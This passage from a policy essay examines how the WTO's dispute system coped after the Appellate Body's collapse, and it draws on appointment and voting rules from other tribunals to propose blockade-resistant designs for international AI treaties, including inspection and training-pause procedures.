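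Arbitrators made the first MPIA award in December 2022. Colombia had put anti-dumping duties on frozen fries from Belgium, Germany and the Netherlands, and the arbitrators mostly upheld a panel ruling against it. They also gave effect to Article 17.6(ii), the rule on permissible readings that the United States accused the Appellate Body of ignoring in the zeroing cases. Howse, in *Unappealable but not Unappealing*, thinks they handled the rule better than the Appellate Body had. The EU and Colombia then went back to a panel over whether Colombia had complied, and the DSB adopted that panel's report only in November 2025.

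The second award, which the law firm Aceris Law discusses in a July 2025 note, went against a great power, China. Chinese courts had been forbidding owners of telecoms patents to sue in other countries while a case was pending in China, and threatening daily fines if they did. The EU complained about these orders, known as anti-suit injunctions, in 2022. The panel rejected most of the EU's case. On 21 July 2025 the arbitrators reversed the panel on the main point, found that China's policy broke the WTO's agreement on intellectual property, and gave China 90 days to comply.

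China took part throughout, although it had boycotted the South China Sea arbitration. The case also shows that complainants need appeals as much as respondents do. Without the MPIA, the EU could have appealed only to the Appellate Body, which can no longer hear cases, and the Chinese policy would have stayed in place.

The Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA) has produced only two awards in six years. It may also affect disputes that never reach appeal, because a government has more reason to settle or accept a panel's ruling if it expects any appeal to be heard. China and Australia both belong to the MPIA, and China lifted its duties on Australian barley in August 2023, before a panel had published a ruling on them. But relations between the two countries were also improving at the time, so it is hard to know how much the arrangement contributed.

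Governments outside the MPIA can still agree to arbitrate a single case. The EU and Türkiye did so over Turkish rules that favoured locally made medicines, and the arbitrators ruled mainly for the EU in July 2022.

### The EU's countermeasures and the United States

The European Union also passed a law that lets it retaliate without a final ruling. The European Commission proposed the law in 2019 (*Let's go to arbitration a solution to the WTO Appellate Body impasse*, Kluwer Regulating for Globalization Blog, 2020), and it took effect in February 2021. It applies when the EU has won at least part of a case before a panel and the other side refuses arbitration, then appeals to the Appellate Body, which can no longer hear the case. The Commission may then raise tariffs, limit imports or restrict access to public contracts, in proportion to the harm.

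A serious legal objection to the law is that the Dispute Settlement Understanding forbids members to retaliate without the DSB's permission, and the EU would be acting on a ruling that the DSB has not adopted. The Commission relies on general international law, which lets a state take proportionate countermeasures against another that breaks its obligations. It argues that a government cannot block the WTO procedure and then insist that its opponent follow it. That seems fair, but if every government reasoned this way, each would again decide for itself whether it had been wronged.

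Indonesia's nickel ban was an obvious target for the law. In July 2023 the Commission asked European companies for their views on using the law against the ban, but it had imposed no measures by September 2025, when the EU and Indonesia concluded negotiations on a trade agreement.

None of these substitutes binds the United States, which has not joined the MPIA and can refuse arbitration in any dispute. The EU's law could make an appeal into the void more damaging for Washington, but it gives no court power over the United States, and a government that used it would have to expect American tariffs in return. The trade lawyer Simon Lester hopes that a record of good MPIA awards might persuade a later US administration to accept something similar in place of the Appellate Body.

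### Reform talks up to November 2026

In June 2022 trade ministers promised talks to produce a fully working dispute system by 2024. Marco Molina, Guatemala's deputy ambassador to the WTO, coordinated the talks from February 2023 until his government reportedly dismissed him a year later. By then negotiators had a long draft on making panels faster and simpler, but they had not settled how to handle appeals. The United States had contributed a paper without proposals. Usha Dwarka-Canabady of Mauritius took over in May 2024, and members missed the deadline that December. Their positions have come closer only on helping developing countries use the system, according to Trade β Blog's *WTO reform talks from 2022* (2026).

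When Trump returned to office in 2025, American delegates told the Dispute Settlement Body that they were still considering whether the system could be reformed. The United States has since pressed for an understanding that each member alone decides when the security exception applies. Vahini Naidu, in a July 2026 note on the South Centre's *Appellate Body* page, warns that this would put industrial policy beyond challenge for countries that can use the exception, which most developing countries cannot. The understanding would also settle the steel dispute in the United States' favour.

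Ministers met again in Yaoundé, Cameroon, from 26 to 30 March 2026, and ended the meeting without an overall declaration (World Economic Forum, *MC14 in Yaoundé*, 2026). Members called dispute settlement reform a priority, but many wanted to resume work only "once the time is right" (eTrade for all, *Ministers exchange views on key WTO topics, consider paths forward at MC14*). A draft declaration on wider WTO reform postponed recommendations until the next conference (Down To Earth, *WTO MC14*). Third World Network (2026) blames the United States for the deadlock, while Trade β Blog attributes it more broadly to clashing national interests and politicians who give their negotiators in Geneva little help.

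The DSB chose Brazil's ambassador, Guilherme de Aguiar Patriota, as its chair in April. Kanth (2026), in *Brazil takes helm at DSB as US maintains Appellate Body blockage*, thought this improved the prospects for reform, and Patriota restarted the discussions in June. Members have since held information sessions, including one on 27 October about making panel reports final. This change would abolish all appeals, including appeals into the void, but nobody could then correct a panel's mistakes. The United States would also have to agree to give up its ability to block rulings by appealing them.

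The wider reform talks are going no better. *Talks rich in ideas, but poor (so far) in prospects of agreement* (Trade β Blog, 2026) calls the latest reports on them "soul destroying reading".

### Routine cases and great-power cases

Howse argues that the system is less broken than its critics claim. He pointed out in 2023 that governments were still bringing cases and that panels still followed the Appellate Body's earlier rulings, so officials could predict fairly well how a panel would read the rules. He also thinks people remember the old system too fondly. The EU put up with retaliation for years rather than comply with rulings on hormone-treated beef and bananas. Antigua won the right to retaliate against the United States over internet gambling but never found a way to use it.

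More recent figures support part of this. In *Litigating Rivalry*, Comerma (2026) finds that governments have continued to file and settle disputes with the largest powers, and counts 165 cases against the United States up to September 2025, ten more than USTR counted in early 2020. But filing a complaint takes little effort, and a government may do it to satisfy its exporters or to have something to trade away in talks. Comerma describes litigation among the great powers as partly a way to gain bargaining leverage.

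Naidu concludes the opposite from the Inflation Reduction Act case, arguing that large members can keep prohibited subsidies without meaningful consequence. CSIS made much the same point about tariffs. These opposing assessments mostly concern different disputes. The system still works where both governments want a settlement or have promised to arbitrate, and even the United States has let smaller defeats stand. But a ruling against tariffs or subsidies that its president cares about no longer exposes the United States to lawful retaliation.

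An earlier steel case suggests that this threat used to matter. President George W. Bush imposed tariffs of up to 30 per cent on steel in March 2002, and the Appellate Body ruled against them on 10 November 2003. The EU prepared to retaliate against about $2.2 billion of American goods, choosing some from states that Bush needed in the next election. Bush lifted the tariffs on 4 December. He said they had done their job, and they were due to end in 2005 anyway, but the timing strongly suggests that the EU's list had some influence.

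In 2018 China and Türkiye raised their own tariffs on American goods without waiting for a ruling. Norway and Switzerland relied on the WTO alone, and the rulings they won in 2022 have never taken effect.

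## Appointment and voting rules that resist a blockade

Norway and Switzerland could probably enforce their steel rulings today if the WTO's negotiators had written one more sentence about appointing appeal judges. In *The Demise of the WTO Appellate Body*, Van den Bossche (2021) argues that the crisis holds lessons for international courts in general. He served on the Appellate Body himself, and the United States kept his seat empty after his term ended in 2017. Drafters of an AI treaty can choose from at least seven rules that resist such a blockade.

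| Rule | Who uses it | Where it stops a blockade |
| --- | --- | --- |
| States elect judges by majority | ICJ, law of the sea tribunal | Forming the tribunal |
| Judges stay until replaced | ICJ, law of the sea tribunal | Forming the tribunal |
| An outsider fills empty seats | Law of the sea arbitration, Iran–United States Claims Tribunal | Forming the tribunal |
| Nominations stand without agreement | North American trade agreement (USMCA), in a mild form | Forming the tribunal |
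| Parties to a dispute do not vote | ICAO Council | Adopting the ruling |
| The first ruling binds if no appeal is possible | Indonesia and Vietnam, in one WTO case | Adopting the ruling |
| A fallback tribunal hears appeals | MPIA | Forming the tribunal and adopting the ruling |

None of these rules helps against a state that never consents, and only one of the examples does much about a state that ignores the result.

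### Keeping the seats filled

*The Uniqueness of WTO Court Elections as Compared to other Multilateral Courts* (Dobre and Charnovitz, 2020) compares the Appellate Body with the ICJ, the International Criminal Court and the law of the sea tribunal in Hamburg. Of the four, only the Appellate Body requires consensus to appoint a judge. Candidates for the Hamburg tribunal's 21 seats need support from two-thirds of the states voting in a secret ballot. Under that rule, the United States would have needed more than 50 other governments to vote with it to keep a WTO seat empty.

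Voting rules that resist a blockade can leave a great power without its own judge. The United Kingdom failed to get its ICJ judge re-elected in 2017, and Russia failed in 2023. Both states remain parties to the Court's Statute, which lets a state without a judge of its nationality name one for its own case. China and Russia also joined the law of the sea convention with its two-thirds rule, so great powers seem willing to accept this risk.

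Drafters should write the majority rule into the article on appointments, because adding it later is hard. *Appointing Appellate Body Members by Majority* (2021) contains a draft interpretation that would let WTO members vote when consensus fails. The interpretation relies on the absence of a consensus rule in the Dispute Settlement Understanding's article on appointments, since several other articles have their own. Lawyers still disagree about whether the existing rules allow such a vote. An AI treaty could avoid this argument with a sentence such as "if members do not agree within 30 days, they vote".

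Judges at the ICJ and the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea also stay in office until their successors take over. Under this rule, the Appellate Body would still have had six members in December 2019, since only Hyun Chong Kim had resigned. But a government that likes the sitting judges can keep them for years by blocking their successors. The United States objected to judges finishing old cases after their terms ended, so it would probably also object to them taking new ones.

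The MIRI drafts need this rule for the Director-General, who heads the technical staff. In both drafts, the Executive Council appoints the Director-General for four years, the same term as an Appellate Body member. In the agreement by Scher and colleagues, the United States or China could probably leave the post empty when the term ends, because both must agree to the appointment. Either could also hold up the budget. Two short additions would prevent this by keeping the Director-General in office until replaced and continuing last year's budget until the Council adopts a new one.

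An outside appointing authority, which filled the seats in the South China Sea arbitration, has also worked between two hostile governments. In 1981 Iran and the United States set up a claims tribunal in The Hague as part of the deal that freed the American hostages. Each government names three of the tribunal's nine members, and those six choose the other three. If they can't agree, an appointing authority chooses them. The tribunal has disposed of more than 3,900 cases, even though two Iranian members assaulted a Swedish colleague in 1984.

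The two governments also arranged for compliance in advance by putting a billion dollars of Iranian money into an account that paid American claimants who won. The United States accepted neutral judges partly because its own citizens had most of the claims, and Iran because it wanted its frozen assets back. An AI treaty could set up a similar account, with each side depositing money to compensate the victim of a false accusation or an unlawful attack.

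Negative consensus would be the strongest protection against a blockade of appointments, because a nominee would be rejected only if every state objected. But if five people stood for one seat, all five would pass, because each would have at least one supporter. Someone would first have to reduce the list to one name, and whoever did so would effectively choose the judge.

The USMCA, the trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, has a milder version. Each government names up to ten possible panelists, and if the three cannot agree on a joint list within a month of the treaty taking effect, everyone they have named goes on it. A respondent also cannot block a panel by refusing to help choose its members, as the United States had done to Mexico in a sugar dispute under the previous agreement. On 10 December 2019, the day the Appellate Body lost its quorum, the three governments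 signed the amendment that prevents this.

The United States will accept a tribunal it can't block, at least in a treaty it wants with two neighbours. That doesn't guarantee it will comply with the rulings. It lost a USMCA case about car parts in December 2022 and still had not changed its rules two years later.

### Getting past a blocked vote or an empty court

ICAO's rule that parties to a dispute cannot vote on it would not have prevented the Appellate Body's collapse, because an appointment is not a dispute and has no parties to exclude. A treaty could bar any state with a pending case from voting on judges, but this would nearly always exclude the United States, China and the European Union.

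A rule that makes a panel's ruling final when nobody can hear an appeal would have changed governments' incentives to block appointments. Indonesia and Vietnam agreed on something close to this in March 2019 for the next stage of a steel case, promising not to appeal if the Appellate Body had fewer than three members available. If the same rule had applied to everyone, a government that emptied the Appellate Body would have lost its own right to appeal. The United States faced more complaints than any other member, so it would have had good reason to fill the seats. But the rule would also make panels' mistakes permanent, and a government that usually wins before panels might block appointments to protect its victories.

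A fallback tribunal can preserve appeals, but the MPIA does so only for states that chose to join it. The blog post *The WTO's Tale of Two Dispute Systems* describes the result as binding review for members and "legal limbo for the rest". An AI treaty should therefore put the fallback in its main text, so that every party accepts it on joining. This might deter the United States, which, according to Gao, now opposes having a second level of judges at all.

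### A changed voting rule for the MIRI drafts

In the treaty published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a majority of the 15-member Council can find a violation, the accused may vote, and the Council needs ten members to meet. A better rule might read:

1. The accuser and the accused may speak but not vote.
2. The Council finds a violation if more than half of its other members vote for the finding, however many attend.
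3. If a complaint names several states, the Council votes on each separately, and only that state and the accuser sit out.

The recusal in the first sentence has little effect on how many votes an accuser needs. If a majority means eight of 15, an accuser with a seat needs seven other votes under the original rule, and it still needs seven after both sides lose their votes. Recusal mainly spares the Council the embarrassment of a state voting to acquit itself. The second sentence matters more, because it removes the quorum that a boycott could exploit. The third stops an accuser from disqualifying hostile voters by adding them to the complaint.

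Recusal can't repair the two-member Council of Scher and colleagues, since it would leave nobody to decide. That agreement needs outsiders:

1. If the United States and China do not agree on a complaint within 24 hours, it goes to five reviewers: one American, one Chinese and three from other countries.
2. Within 48 hours, three of the five may order an inspection or a 30-day pause in training. Three may also find a violation once they have the evidence.
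3. Reviewers stay until replaced. The two governments choose the three outsiders together, and an appointing authority fills any seat still empty after 30 days.
4. Any penalty beyond the pause needs the consent of both governments.

The agreement already contains parts of this. The technical staff can order a pause if monitoring of a declared run shows worrying abilities, and the Director-General can change some technical limits for 30 days in an emergency. But either government can veto the staff's decisions. Under the change, neither government could veto a pause alone, and pauses could also apply to undeclared runs.

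### China accuses the United States

Suppose China reports that an American company is training a model with 5 × 10²⁴ operations in an undeclared building in Texas. The building holds 10,000 H100 chips, so the run takes about 15 days. On the 15-member Council, six of the 13 members besides China and the United States take the American side.

| Rule | What happens | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 members, original | The United States and its six supporters stay away, leaving eight members, two short of a quorum | No decision |
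| 15 members, changed | The six stay away, and the other seven vote for the finding | Violation found |
| Two members, original | The United States withholds its consent | No inspection and probably no finding |
| Two members, changed | The three outside reviewers outvote the American one | Inspection and pause ordered by day 3 |

On the larger Council, the new rule helps only if Washington has five or six supporters. With four, Washington would lose under either rule, and with seven, which a great power could quite possibly find, it would win under either.

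The change to the two-member Council makes much more difference. The pause would come when the run was about a fifth complete, and inspectors could enter the building the next day. If they found ordinary web servers, the reviewers could lift the pause at once, and the company would have lost a few days. But with 100,000 chips, the run would finish in a day and a half, before the reviewers voted.

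The United States could still refuse access, but China would then have a ruling from neutral reviewers to show other governments, instead of just its own accusation and an American denial.

Neither government seems likely to agree now to let three outside reviewers send foreign inspectors into a secret military site. USTR's objection to "three individuals sitting in Geneva" fits these reviewers almost word for word, and the precedents for neutral judges mostly concern money and trade. The two governments might accept a power that lasts 30 days and can't be used to take away hardware, particularly if each feared the other's hidden projects more than it valued its own.

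A treaty could also apply different voting rules to different subjects. Jianyun Huang suggests on Völkerrechtsblog a framework convention followed by protocols, and specialised bodies with "tailored voting rules". States could then accept outside reviewers for inspections without accepting them for other matters.

### Is a veto a safeguard?

There is a serious case for keeping the veto, since it is the simplest protection against mistakes and abuse. Under the book's treaty, a mistaken or hostile majority could take away a country's AI chips, and the country could not appeal. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement creates some risk of authoritarian abuse, though they think the risk is smaller than the one the world already faces.

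The history of trade disputes gives this argument some support. Tsinghua CISS (2025) argues that panels read treaties cautiously under the GATT because any government could block their reports. Once adoption became automatic, judges could interpret treaties more boldly. *Political underpinnings of WTO’s partial resilience in the post-Trump era* (Shukla) credits the WTO's survival partly to an institutional design that rests on its members' consent.

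In *Loophole or Fire Alarm?* (2021), Vidigal describes two ways to see the blocking of appointments. It might be a fire alarm, which a member may pull when the institution goes wrong, or a loophole that nobody should use. He thinks WTO members must declare it a loophole, or blocking will become a regular bargaining tactic and appointing seven new judges will not solve the problem. He would prefer members to make that declaration by consensus, which means persuading the United States.

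A veto held by two states protects only those two, which weakens the argument as applied to AI. A safeguard against an abusive authority should protect the countries most exposed to abuse, which generally lack a permanent seat.

A veto also cannot prevent a bombing, the most dangerous act in the MIRI drafts, because a state can take Protective Actions without a vote.

Other safeguards would protect more countries. The Council could need the support of two-thirds of the members entitled to vote before it took away hardware. With 13 such members, that is nine votes, so an accused state could keep its hardware by persuading five governments not to support the measure. Orders could expire unless the Council renewed them, and judges could review them afterwards. A group led by former WTO head Peter Sutherland suggested in a 2004 report on the organization's future that a member blocking a widely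 supported measure should declare in writing, with reasons, that a vital national interest was at stake. That would at least make it harder to block a measure as a bargaining tactic.

A veto over lasting penalties is therefore defensible as a way to get the great powers to join, so the changed rule for the two-member Council keeps it. A veto over inspections is much harder to defend, because it lets the accused hide the evidence that would show whether the authority was abusing its power.

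### How far the comparison with trade holds

Few authors on AI institutions discuss the Appellate Body's collapse, but *Treaty-Following AI* does. It proposes that states build AI agents to refuse any instruction that would break a chosen treaty, and that a special tribunal could settle what the treaty means. The article cites the fight over the Appellate Body as a warning about poor treaty design, but doesn't single out the appointment rule. It also notes that WTO judges came to dominate the interpretation of agreements, even though the members had reserved authoritative interpretation for themselves. If an AI tribunal drifted in the same way, the agents' behaviour would too, and states might leave.

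One of its ideas, letting the tribunal decide hypothetical cases in advance, would help with speed. For example, the tribunal could rule on whether three linked buildings count as one data centre before anyone built them. The United States attacked the Appellate Body for deciding questions it did not need to, so the treaty should grant this power explicitly. If a blockade emptied the tribunal, the agents would presumably go on following its old rulings and answer new questions for themselves.

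The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being* (2025) praises the WTO's "consensus-building" and its binding arbitration. It does not mention that the consensus rule let one member disable that arbitration, but it does warn that AI governance cannot simply copy older institutions.

That warning is most clearly right about time. A trade ruling can wait because the harm is mostly financial. If violations continue, the winner can impose tariffs, and later governments can lift the tariffs on both sides. A banned training run may finish within days or weeks. The finished model fits on a few portable drives, so inspectors could not be sure that every copy was gone. Tariffs could punish the country that trained the model but would not remove it. The closest equivalent to retaliation in kind would be for the accuser to train a dangerous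 model too.

The evidence differs as well. Trade disputes usually concern published laws and tariffs, so the parties argue mainly about what the rules mean. Scher and colleagues chose numerical limits partly to avoid such arguments. Disputes under their agreement would more often be about what is happening inside a closed building, so access for inspectors is more urgent than a court of appeal.

Some AI disputes could wait, such as a claim for compensation after a false accusation or a complaint about leaked chip designs. The WTO's experience applies almost directly to these disputes, and an ordinary tribunal would be enough if no single state could block appointments to it.

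Blocking an AI treaty could also be much quicker than blocking the Appellate Body, which took about two and a half years to lose its quorum. Under either MIRI draft, an accused state that had approved no inspectors could stop an inspection on the day it was due.
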